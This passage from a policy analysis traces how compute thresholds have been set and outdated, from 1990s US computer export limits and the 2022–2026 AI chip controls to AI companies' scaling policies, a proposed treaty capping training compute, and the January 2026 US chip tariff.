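An ordinary processor ran at roughly 1,700 to 2,500 MTOPS in October 1999, according to manufacturers' figures in GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktop computers at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS in 2004, which means performance grew by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 a year. To stay at a fixed multiple of an ordinary desktop, the limit would have had to double every two to two and a half years. In 1993, officials thought they would need to review the limit within 18 to 24 months, a similar interval, according to the White House fact sheet *Export Controls on Computers* (1995).

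The limit stayed the same for three and a half years after January 1996, and by the summer of 1999 it was badly out of date. White House officials said at a briefing, which the Bureau of Export Administration published, that they expected a laptop costing a few thousand dollars to exceed the 2,000 MTOPS military limit that autumn. Presidents then raised the limit five times in two and a half years.

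Over the six years from 1996, the civilian limit rose 27-fold, or by a factor of 1.7 a year. It rose faster than desktops improved because officials first compared it with machines of up to eight processors and later with 32-processor servers. Even eight-processor machines went from about 9,000 MTOPS in October 1999 to an expected 26,000 in early 2001, so the limit would have had to double every ten months to keep up with them.

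The limit also expired quickly because officials left so little room above the machines they had in mind. If a limit starts at h times the speed of a typical machine, and such machines get g times faster each year, then

years until the machine reaches the limit = ln h ÷ ln g

The August 2000 limit was only 1.08 times the speed of the machine expected a few months later. If speeds grew 1.4 times a year, that machine's successors would reach the limit in under three months. To make a limit last two years at that rate, officials would have had to set it at twice the machine's speed, which would have allowed exports of computers that nobody was selling yet.

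### Congress's waiting period

Congress became alarmed after several unlicensed sales, including illegal sales of 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In November 1997, it passed a law requiring exporters to notify the government before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to the middle group of countries. The president could raise this notice level only by sending Congress a justification and then waiting 180 days. By contrast, changes to the licence limit for civilian buyers usually took effect immediately.

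A new notice level had to wait 180 days to take effect, and in that time eight-processor machines became about 50 percent faster. The level of 12,500 MTOPS took effect on 14 August 2000, and 16 days later Clinton announced that he would replace it with 28,000. That October Congress cut the wait to 60 days, in which machines would become about 15 percent faster. The level of 85,000 took effect in March 2001, two months after it was announced (Federal Register, 2001).

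Officials also had to find every place in the regulations where a limit appeared. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) acknowledges that they repeatedly forgot to update a clause on licensing procedure that exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS.

### The evidence for each increase

The president's report to Congress had to address whether other countries could supply such computers, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO repeatedly found the justifications inadequate. The 1996 increase, which predated the law, rested largely on a Stanford University study. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study had no empirical evidence for its conclusion that computers up to 7,000 MTOPS would soon be impossible to control. The number of computer export licences fell from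 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) points out that the president's August 2000 report covered 22 military uses, although a study for the government had identified 172 at speeds up to the new limit.

The last increase is the best documented. In August 2001 an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, wrote to the Commerce Department asking for a higher limit. In December the president's report predicted that servers with 32 Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten companies that would make them. GAO asked all ten and found that by May 2002 only Unisys was producing one, and some of the others had no plans to. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply. Officials told GAO this was because industry had made its case informally.

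Defense Department officials told GAO that the figure was based on the market and on what they could realistically control, not on the computers' military uses. Machines of 190,000 MTOPS or less could meet 98 percent of the department's computing needs. The old limit had put little burden on exporters, who in 2001 applied for only 16 licences at or above 85,000 MTOPS and received 15.

The government's better argument was that buyers could get around the limit by linking many small computers into a cluster. By 2000, clusters built from ordinary parts reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while the limit for a single machine was 28,000. In January 2001, the outgoing Clinton administration concluded that there were "no meaningful or effective control measures for computer hardware", according to IT World Canada's *U.S. government throws in towel on computer export limits*. GAO replied that clusters were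 hard to operate and cited a Defense Department finding that they were less capable than a single fast machine.

GAO was right that the government had not done the analysis the law required. But later events have supported the government's view of clusters. Developers now train the largest AI models on clusters of many thousands of chips, and a limit on single machines would have missed more and more of the world's computing power. Still, the parts were so widely available partly because American companies had sold them abroad. GAO found in 1998 that countries such as China and Russia couldn't readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

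### Replacing the unit

By 2000, industry and government experts agreed that MTOPS was a poor measure. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored the speed of its memory and connections. Two machines with the same rating could differ in real performance by a factor of two.

The unit also gave generous credit for arithmetic on short numbers. A computer stores a number in a fixed count of bits, and calculations with fewer bits are less precise but usually faster. The 1994 rule adjusted for this by multiplying a processor's speed by

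L = 1/3 + (number of bits ÷ 96)

The rating counted a 64-bit operation in full, a 32-bit operation as two-thirds and a 16-bit operation as half. A processor that doubled its speed each time the numbers became half as long therefore had a rating a third higher at 32 bits than at 64, and twice as high at 16. In the late 1990s chipmakers added arithmetic on short numbers to cheap processors for video and sound. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which had succeeded the Bureau of Export Administration, found that the ratings overstated these processors' scientific performance by up to a factor of two.

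In April 2006 the US government replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops, which count only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second. Operations on vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, have a weight of 0.9, and all others 0.3. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a vector machine reached at 0.83 trillion operations per second and an ordinary cluster at 2.5 trillion. Officials chose this level partly because Chinese clusters made of standard parts were already that fast. They later raised this limit too. One increase came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016), which adopted a change agreed with other exporting countries.

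### The AI chip limits of 2022 and 2023

The 2006 unit is almost useless for AI chips, which do most of their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits but fewer than 20 trillion at 64 bits. When the government restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022, it therefore chose a measure that counts short operations. It later named this total processing performance (TPP):

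TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The A100 has a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992. The rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition was meant to single out chips suited to large clusters. Nvidia avoided it by making the A800, and later the H800, for the Chinese market. These chips kept their full arithmetic speed but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 had a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it.

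In October 2023 the government dropped the connection test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own. It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a company could have avoided the limit by splitting a powerful chip into several smaller ones. For example, a chip with a TPP of 6,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres could be split into three chips with a TPP of 2,000 each, all below 4,800. The new rule still covers these smaller chips because it includes any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, and each of them has a density of 7.5. A second band with lighter controls covers somewhat weaker chips.

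Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 was just under the 2,400 at which one part of the second band began, and the chip's area was large enough to keep its performance density below the limit in the other part. But the H20 had faster memory than the H100, Nvidia's leading chip when the 2023 rule came out, which made it good at running trained models, especially reasoning models that produce long answers. Consumer products also reached the limit, as laptops had in 1999. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, had a TPP of about 5,300, and Nvidia made a slower version for China.

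Later changes both tightened and loosened the controls. A rule of January 2025 would have capped the total TPP that many countries could import, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 because of its memory and connection speeds, and in the summer it agreed to let sales resume. In January 2026 it began considering licence applications for China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, if a chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters still needed a licence for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, but the ceiling for case-by-case review was 4.4 times as high, so chips like Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, qualified for it.

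Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that these controls assume officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect smuggling through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting chips in the cloud or combining many weaker ones. The controls provide no way to do any of this. Combining weaker chips is the old problem of clusters, which a more accurate rating for single chips doesn't solve.

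### What counts as an operation

How much an operation counts depends on the rule. The table compares a chip's rating with its rating for 64-bit arithmetic alone, assuming the chip's speed doubles each time the numbers become half as long.

| Shortest numbers the chip handles | Plain count of operations | MTOPS formula of 1994 | Weighted teraflops of 2006 | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
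| 32 bits | 2 | 1.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 bits | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 bits | 8 | 3.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 bits | 16 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

TPP seems to be the best measure for AI chips because a chipmaker can't change the rating just by quoting the speed for another number format, but it doesn't capture the gains from training with shorter numbers. The H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but its TPP is about 15,800 either way. Researchers have learned to train good models this way, and DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for much of V3's training. If an 8-bit operation contributes almost as much to the model as a 16-bit one, switching to 8 bits makes the same chip nearly twice as useful for training without changing its TPP.

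The EU and California training-compute thresholds count operations without adjusting for the length of the numbers used. Under the usual formula, a run has the same number of operations at 16 bits as at 8, so using shorter numbers makes the run cheaper but doesn't take a model below the threshold. Shorter numbers can also make the count a worse guide to capability, because 10^25 operations at 4 bits may produce a weaker model than 10^25 at 16 bits. Number length did affect which clusters reached the limit in Biden's executive order, since reaching it took twice as many H100s at 16 bits as at 8.

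New chip designs also make performance hard to measure. The January 2026 rule measures the bandwidth of a chip's external memory. Groq's processors keep their data in memory on the chip and have no such external memory, so their bandwidth under this test is zero, although they move data more than ten times as fast as Nvidia's B200. Other designs perform a larger piece of mathematics as a single step, which makes it unclear how many operations to count. Anyone taxing chips by their performance would have to settle the same questions.

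### A limit tied to China's own chips

In August 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) proposed a limit that would adjust every year. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, called this a rolling technical threshold in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. Under the proposal, American companies could sell China chips at most marginally better than the best it could make itself at a commercially relevant scale. Moolenaar wanted to keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware without giving them much better chips than they already had.

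The limit would use four measures: TPP, performance density, connection speed and memory bandwidth. Intelligence agencies would assess China's chip industry each year, and the Commerce Department would use their assessment to set the figures. The letter doesn't define a marginal improvement. If it meant 10 percent better, and China's best mass-produced chip had a TPP of 10,000, the limit would be 11,000. If the Chinese chip reached 14,000 the next year, the limit would rise to 15,400, however much American chips had improved. A limit set as a share of the best American chip's performance would rise as Nvidia's chips improved, even if Chinese chips didn't.

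Moolenaar also proposed keeping China's total AI computing power, from both domestic and imported chips, at or below 10 percent of America's. Such a cap addresses the problem of clusters, which a limit on individual chips cannot. The letter cites forecasts for 2025 of up to 200,000 AI chips from Huawei and about 14 million deployed by American companies. If all these chips were equally fast and nothing else counted, the cap would be 1.4 million chips, which would leave room for 1.2 million imports. Because the chips differ, officials would have to add up their performance in a common unit, which is difficult.

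The rolling threshold suits a policy of preserving a lead, but it doesn't keep any particular capability out of reach. If American computing power tripled in a year, the cap on China's would triple too, and if algorithmic efficiency also tripled, China's permitted effective compute would grow ninefold. The threshold also gives American chipmakers a reason to overstate how good Huawei's chips are, since a higher estimate means more sales.

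### Lessons for adjustable thresholds

The computer limits show that officials can change a threshold quickly. From 1998, the Clinton administration reviewed the limits about every six months, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*. The European Commission has had the power to change its threshold throughout the AI Act's short life but hasn't used it. A short legal procedure helps but can't explain the difference by itself, because the Commission's three-month wait is shorter than the 180 days Congress first imposed. American computer companies also kept asking for higher limits.

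The companies also supplied much of the evidence. The Commerce Department could have checked their claims with its own study of foreign supply, but the law didn't require one, and senior officials told GAO the department lacked the resources. Under Moolenaar's proposal, the agencies assessing China's chips would at least not depend on the chipmakers for information, but their estimate would be secret, so outsiders couldn't check it.

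An index could reduce this dependence, and GAO described two proposals for one in 2000. Under the first, the Commerce Department would determine every six months which American processors had entered mass production, and set the limit at a multiple of one processor's speed. Critics doubted that the sales data would be reliable, and a government official objected that the limit would have nothing to do with national security. The second proposal was to require a licence for any computer fast enough to appear on the Top 500 list, a public ranking of the world's most powerful machines. Its advocates liked that the measurements were open and that one or two new chips couldn't suddenly change the limit. Like Kumar and Manning's relative threshold for AI models, such a limit would follow the frontier without anyone having to lobby for it.

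Both indexes would have raised the limit as computers improved, because the aim was to stop controlling ordinary products, whereas a limit meant to mark a fixed level of danger would not have changed. In 2001, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's weapons designers. The limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS the next year. But by 2004, a limit of 10,000 would have covered many ordinary desktops. The White House had already argued in 1999 that no level of computing power clearly separated military from civilian uses, and that officials had to raise the limit because they couldn't control commodity products.

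A fixed-danger threshold for AI training is even harder to maintain than the computer limit, because it has to fall as algorithms improve. Companies gained sales when the government raised the computer limit, but lowering a training-compute threshold brings more developers under the law, which gives them a strong reason to oppose it. Governments do sometimes tighten limits against an industry's wishes. The United States did so with AI chips in 2023, but those rules restricted sales to a foreign rival, and it loosened them again in 2026. A regulator that has to make a new decision for every reduction will probably fall behind. If the law instead lowered the threshold each year unless the regulator published evidence for stopping, companies would have to argue for a change, and delay would no longer help them.

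## Thresholds corrected for algorithmic progress: company safety policies and a proposed treaty

The thresholds in the EU and California count operations, so someone has to lower them when algorithms improve. A rule can instead count effective compute, which rises with better algorithms and more operations. Two AI companies wrote such rules for themselves in 2023. A treaty proposed in 2025 counts operations, but it would also restrict the research that lets developers do more with each operation.

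### A test after every fourfold rise

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September. The company promised to test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. If a model showed warning signs before the matching security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December, called for tests after a twofold increase in effective compute.

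A trigger like this doesn't go out of date the way a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations does, because it compares each model with an earlier one from the same company. If better data doubles a model's effective compute and a larger run doubles it again, the model is due for tests, even though its operation count has only doubled.

Anthropic also wanted a safety margin, so it aimed to design the tests so that warning signs would appear at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that narrowly passed one round of tests could have at most four times the effective compute at which warning signs appear by the next round, which left a factor of 1.5 before the danger level.

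Anthropic planned to track effective compute through the loss on a test set. If the avoidable part of the loss follows a scaling law with slope β, then

rise in effective compute = (old avoidable loss ÷ new avoidable loss)^(1/β)

With the slope of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, a 12 percent fall in avoidable loss corresponds to a fourfold rise. But the exponent, 1/β, is then almost 11, which magnifies small errors in measuring the fall. A measured fall of 10 percent would give a 3.1-fold rise and trigger no tests, while 14 percent would give a 5.1-fold rise.

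### From a number to a judgement

The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), kept the fourfold trigger but changed the measurement. Anthropic planned to combine results from several datasets on subjects related to the dangers, such as coding and science, and to calculate how much more compute the old model would have needed for the same improvement. It called this an open research question.

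Anthropic had no measure for gains made after pre-training, so it required a full assessment after six months of them. The previous three-month interval had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The time limit mattered because a trigger based on loss can miss large improvements. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a twofold trigger measured by loss alone might not have required any tests in almost three years of rapid improvement.

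A footnote to the 2024 policy estimates how fast the factors had grown since 2018. Training compute for frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold. An informal guess put gains after pre-training at another threefold a year, which brings the combined growth to 35-fold a year. At these rates, training compute alone takes almost a year to rise fourfold. A fourfold rise takes about seven months when algorithmic efficiency is included, and less than five when post-training gains are also counted.

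The 2024 revision of Anthropic's policy replaced the sixfold margin with informal forecasts. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, because it couldn't confidently predict how much more scaling would make a model dangerous.

Anthropic has since dropped the fourfold trigger too. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Effective compute appears only in an example of what doubling the speed of progress would mean. If operations and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, and at double speed it would grow 81-fold in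 a year.

Anthropic gives competition as the main reason for the wider rewrite of February 2026. It argues that if one developer pauses to add protections and others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. The company also writes that it can't specify far in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. That would also be a reason to drop a numerical trigger.

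The change may not matter much at ordinary rates of progress. If effective compute grows 11.8-fold a year, the 2024 estimate without post-training, it grows 3.4-fold in six months, close to the old fourfold trigger. But if progress doubled in speed, effective compute would grow almost twelvefold in six months, and the company would do an earlier analysis only if it judged for itself that a model was significantly more capable. The fourfold rule would have required tests sooner, provided the company could measure the growth.

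### Why a regulator can't easily copy the calculation

A company can estimate effective compute because it already has the old model, the training recipe and the data. It can train small models at several sizes to find the slope of the old scaling law, and it can hold out a test set that it knows is not in the training data. A regulator would have to get all this from every developer, and much of it is among their most closely guarded secrets.

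A regulator would also need a common baseline, because a fourfold rise over Anthropic's last model doesn't show how that model compares with OpenAI's. Developers split text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes their losses hard to compare. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 are a start, but each company's curves cover only its own models.

Mistakes in estimating effective compute also matter more in law than in a company policy. If Anthropic's estimate for a model is too high, it runs some unnecessary tests. If a legal duty depended on the estimate, a developer would have a reason to choose the baseline and test set that gave the lowest figure, and lawyers could argue about both choices. The developer also couldn't be sure of the result before training, which was the problem with the performance test in SB 1047's April 2024 draft.

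A regulator could still require companies to report their own estimates, and could use those estimates to decide how fast to lower an operation threshold. Even rough figures from several developers would be better evidence than the published models that outside researchers have to rely on.

### A treaty that bans training above 10^24 operations

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes the fixed-danger aim much further. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers AI likely to cause human extinction if developers build systems far more capable than people before learning to control them. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades.

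| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |
| Other runs above 10^22 operations | Allowed only with approval from American and Chinese inspectors, using techniques on an approved list |
| Up to 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |

The treaty would count the operations a training run performs or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so switching to numbers with fewer bits wouldn't reduce the total. Owners of computing clusters more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to keep them in declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many.

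The proposed treaty sets its limit on training compute below what developers already use. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the permitted compute, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and they wanted a buffer against better algorithms.

That buffer has been shrinking since they wrote. If efficiency triples each year, a training run of 10^24 operations in late 2026 can do what took 3 × 10^24 with the methods of a year earlier, which is about as much as DeepSeek-V3 used. The change may be larger still, since Magic spent about half a million dollars to match a leading open model, and that buys roughly 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues expected such progress before any treaty took effect and left the numbers open to negotiation.

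The treaty's technical body could propose lower limits at any time. If waiting would endanger security, its director could lower them immediately, but only for 30 days. The old limits would then return unless the United States and China both agreed to keep the lower ones. Thirty days is fast enough, since the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 9 percent in that time if efficiency triples each year, and by about 29 percent if it grows 60-fold each year. The weakness is that either government could block a permanent reduction, even if better algorithms had already made the old limits too high.

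### How long a falling cap lasts

Even if the coalition lowers the cap each year so that it always stands for the same capability, the cap gets harder to enforce as it falls, because the training it bans needs less and less hardware. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that once a single consumer graphics chip can train a dangerous model, governments probably can't restrain AI by controlling compute. Barnett co-authored the proposed treaty, so his paper develops the treaty's argument and isn't an outside check on it.

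The time this takes depends on how long someone would wait for a forbidden run to finish. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic and working at half their top speed, perform 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. A group willing to wait two years could therefore break the original ban on a cluster it is allowed to keep at home. That wait is impractical for most purposes, so the table below assumes that nobody would wait more than three months. Under that assumption, the cap has to fall eightfold before the cluster can finish a run at the limit in time.

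For the consumer chip, take the RTX 4090. By its export-control rating it has about a third of the H100's performance, so 16 H100s equal about 48 of these cards. A run at the cap fits on one card in three months once the cap has fallen by a factor of 8 × 48 = 384. In each case,

years = ln(fall needed) ÷ ln(yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency)

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Cap fits on 16 H100s after | Cap fits on one consumer card after |
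|---|---|---|
| 60 times a year | 0.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 times a year | 0.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 3 times a year | 1.9 years | 5.4 years |
| 1.2 times a year, if a research ban mostly works | 11 years | 33 years |

The cap would be 2.6 × 10^21 operations by the time it fits on one card, well below the level where the treaty's monitoring begins. The 1.2 in the last row is an assumption, because nobody has tried such a ban. The row shows how much the cap depends on a ban, since without one the limit on large training runs becomes a rule about small clusters within about two years at most.

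The times for the consumer card are probably too short, because the card has much less memory than an H100, which makes large models hard to train on it, and because some of the best algorithmic improvements save less compute in small runs. Faster cards would shorten the times. If cards improve 1.4-fold a year, the 5.4 years fall to 4.1. Faster chips wouldn't change the times for the cluster, because the treaty defines its limit by performance rather than by the number of chips.

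Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer design alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would use up almost all of the eightfold margin at once, and the coalition might not learn of it in time.

Evaders could also combine clusters. Ten permitted clusters could perform 10^24 operations in about two and a half months if they could train one model together over the internet without losing speed. The treaty forbids this, but inspectors would have trouble detecting it. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, making the permitted clusters smaller, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. But smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think officials can easily locate a data centre with 10,000 chips but may find it quite difficult to locate clusters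 of fewer than 100.

Chips that report their own use would help, but they will probably come late. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as counters built into chips, are the least developed. He cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. At threefold progress, a permitted cluster could reach the cap well before then. Scher and colleagues would start with on-site inspectors and hope to refit existing chips within one or two years.

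### Restricting the research

A cap that keeps falling would eventually apply to ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues see this as a problem, because they doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to do so even if they could. This is their main argument for slowing the research, so that the cap doesn't have to fall that far.

The treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on methods for training across scattered clusters. It would also restrict work on designing better AI chips and improving how they are made. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue. The technical body would decide whether each kind of restricted research is banned or allowed under supervision.

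Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they defend it here because a limit on compute alone would let capabilities keep rising through better algorithms. They want the restrictions to be narrow. But if Millidge, Patel and Han are right that most progress comes from better training data, a narrow ban on new model designs would miss most of that progress. The draft treaty counts selecting and generating data among the methods used to create frontier models, so the restrictions could apply to many people who don't think of themselves as AI researchers.

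Governments have restricted research before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private company, and the United States controlled cryptography as a military technology until 1996. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these precedents show governments can adopt such rules but don't show that the rules would work for AI.

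Verification is harder than in the nuclear case because useful experiments can require very little compute. Patel and Han measured six years of progress with runs of at most 10^19 operations, a thousandth of the treaty's monitoring threshold. A single RTX 4090 could do a run of that size in less than half a day. Inspecting data centres would not reveal such runs, so inspectors would have to monitor the researchers.

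Scher and colleagues think enforcing the research ban is feasible because there are few researchers to monitor. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps several hundred are critical to frontier work. Officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in risky organisations, while whistleblowers would get protection and asylum. Inspectors would also read the code and data for every run above 10^22 operations. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

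The inspections should at least make secret discoveries harder to use. If some methods show their advantage only in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, the cap on training would also keep researchers from discovering or confirming them. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware might develop an entirely different approach to AI without anyone noticing. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments might not open classified programmes to a rival's inspectors. A government with no secret programme would also struggle to prove that it had none.

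AI systems that do research themselves may be an even bigger problem. The treaty lets people keep running existing models, because in August 2025 those models didn't clearly seem able to speed up the development of superintelligence. By February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below its threshold for automating AI research, but found it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that the model had reached it. If existing models can find better algorithms, interviews with a few thousand people won't stop progress. Inspectors would have to monitor how people use AI models, which Barnett considers much harder than monitoring training. A model that took thousands of chips to train can run on a few, and a government can't prove to others that it has deleted every copy.

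## Chip taxes set in dollars or as a share of price

A tax on AI chips makes compute more expensive but lets anyone train a model of any size, so the government doesn't have to set a limit on training operations. The closest tax now in force is a 25 percent American tariff on certain advanced chips, which President Trump ordered in January 2026. The tariff was not meant to slow AI, and the largest AI data centres don't pay it, but it shows how much a chip tax depends on its definition of a taxable chip.

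### The American tariff of January 2026

Trump signed the order on 14 January, and the tariff took effect the next day. He used Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The threat was dependence on foreign factories. According to the order (Federal Register, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, 2026), the United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs. Trump wanted to move production to America and, in the meantime, to use imported chips in ways that "accelerate AI innovation in the United States".

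The tariff applies to two narrow bands of chips and to products that contain them. A chip is in a band only if its total processing performance (TPP, the measure used in the export controls) and its memory bandwidth both fall within that band's limits. U.S. Customs and Border Protection lists the limits in *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*.

| TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Chip that fits |
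|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia's H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD's MI325X |

The bands have upper limits, so chips above them are exempt from the tariff. Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is one example. If a chipmaker's products improved 1.4-fold a year, they would pass through the first band in eight months and the second in about two weeks. A tax meant to restrain AI would have no upper limit. The limits make more sense alongside the export rule of the same month, which allows case-by-case review of sales to China for the H200 and the MI325X but not for the B200.

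The tariff exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, consumer electronics, civil industry and the public sector. Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* concludes that it falls mainly on chips that pass through the United States on their way to foreign buyers, including Chinese ones. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Five months before the tariff, Trump had let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and lawyers disputed whether that was legal. An import tariff gets around this ban as long as importers can't reclaim it when the chips leave the country, and the order rules out such refunds. Some of these chips may still escape the tariff, because a deal with Taiwan lets companies that are building chip factories in America import 2.5 times their planned American capacity duty-free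 during construction.

The exemption for data centres covers only facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. If each H100 takes about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, 100 megawatts can power roughly 70,000 of them. Under Clark's assumptions about speed and utilization, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks. The exemption therefore favours the owners of the largest clusters, which a tax aimed at frontier training would most need to cover. A company with a 50-megawatt data centre has to pay the tax unless it qualifies for another exemption.

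Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that companies imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 and paid little or none of the tariff. A 25 percent tariff on all of them would have come to about $36 billion. Hsiao attributes this to the data-centre exemption, but that is probably only part of the explanation, because servers built around the B200 fall outside the tariff's two bands anyway. Ending the exemption but keeping the bands would therefore tax much less than $143 billion of imports.

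### Plans to end the exemption

Trump's order described a second phase with broader tariffs at a "significant" rate and relief for companies that invest in American production. It gave the Commerce Secretary until 1 July to report on the market for data-centre chips, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. Stan (2026) noted in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that the government still hadn't published the report at the end of August.

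On 27 August Politico, citing eight unnamed sources, reported that the administration was considering tariffs on laptops, game consoles and data-centre servers, and that the January exemptions might not carry over (summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*). Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, favoured letting each company import a quota of chips duty-free, in proportion to the production it had promised in America. A week later he confirmed that officials were drafting a "targeted" tariff and said that companies producing in the United States wouldn't pay it (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026).

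The exemption was still under review in late October, when CCIA, a technology industry lobby group, published *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026). CCIA also feared that separate tariffs against countries with too much manufacturing capacity would apply to servers. In November, USTR (2026), the office that handles American trade policy, found against 14 economies in its investigations of excess capacity and proposed measures. But the proposal leaves out IT devices and semiconductors, which already have their own tariff, according to *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져* (안, 2026), a South Korean newspaper article. The August plan had apparently not become law by the end of November, so the largest data centres could go on importing chips without paying the tariff.

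The lobbying group CCIA estimates that a 25 percent tariff on chips and servers would act as a 15.6 percent tax on building a data centre, which implies that chips and servers make up about 62 percent of the cost. It also estimates that the tariff would put about $900 billion of planned investment at risk between 2027 and 2031. That figure doesn't measure how much the tariff would slow AI. CCIA's similar estimate from June counted data centres that companies would build abroad instead as investment at risk, even though models trained there would be no less capable.

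### Three ways to set the rate

Only two of the 34 options for American lawmakers in Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) are chip taxes: a tax on computer equipment, and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. A government that adopted either would still have to decide whether to charge a fixed amount per chip, a percentage of the price, or a fixed amount per unit of performance.

The choice between a fixed tax and a percentage tax matters because chips are getting both faster and more expensive. According to CCIA's figures, the United States imported 9 percent fewer processing units from Mexico, where manufacturers assemble many of its servers, in 2025 than in 2019, but the average unit was worth about 3.5 times as much. A fixed tax on each unit would therefore have raised 9 percent less money in 2025 than in 2019, while a percentage tax would have raised 3.2 times as much.

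CCIA uses the figures to argue against a tariff, because the quantity of imports is falling and only their price is rising. But the number of machines hardly matters for a tax meant to slow AI, because one expensive new server can perform more operations than several old ones.

The table below compares three taxes that each come to $7,500 in year 0, on a chip that costs $30,000 and runs at 1,000 trillion FLOP/s. Every year the latest chip costs 1.2 times as much as the one before and runs 1.68 times as fast, so a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations. Algorithmic efficiency triples each year. In year 0, the capability in the last column takes 10^26 operations, which cost $70 million before tax. For simplicity, the chip is the only cost of computing.

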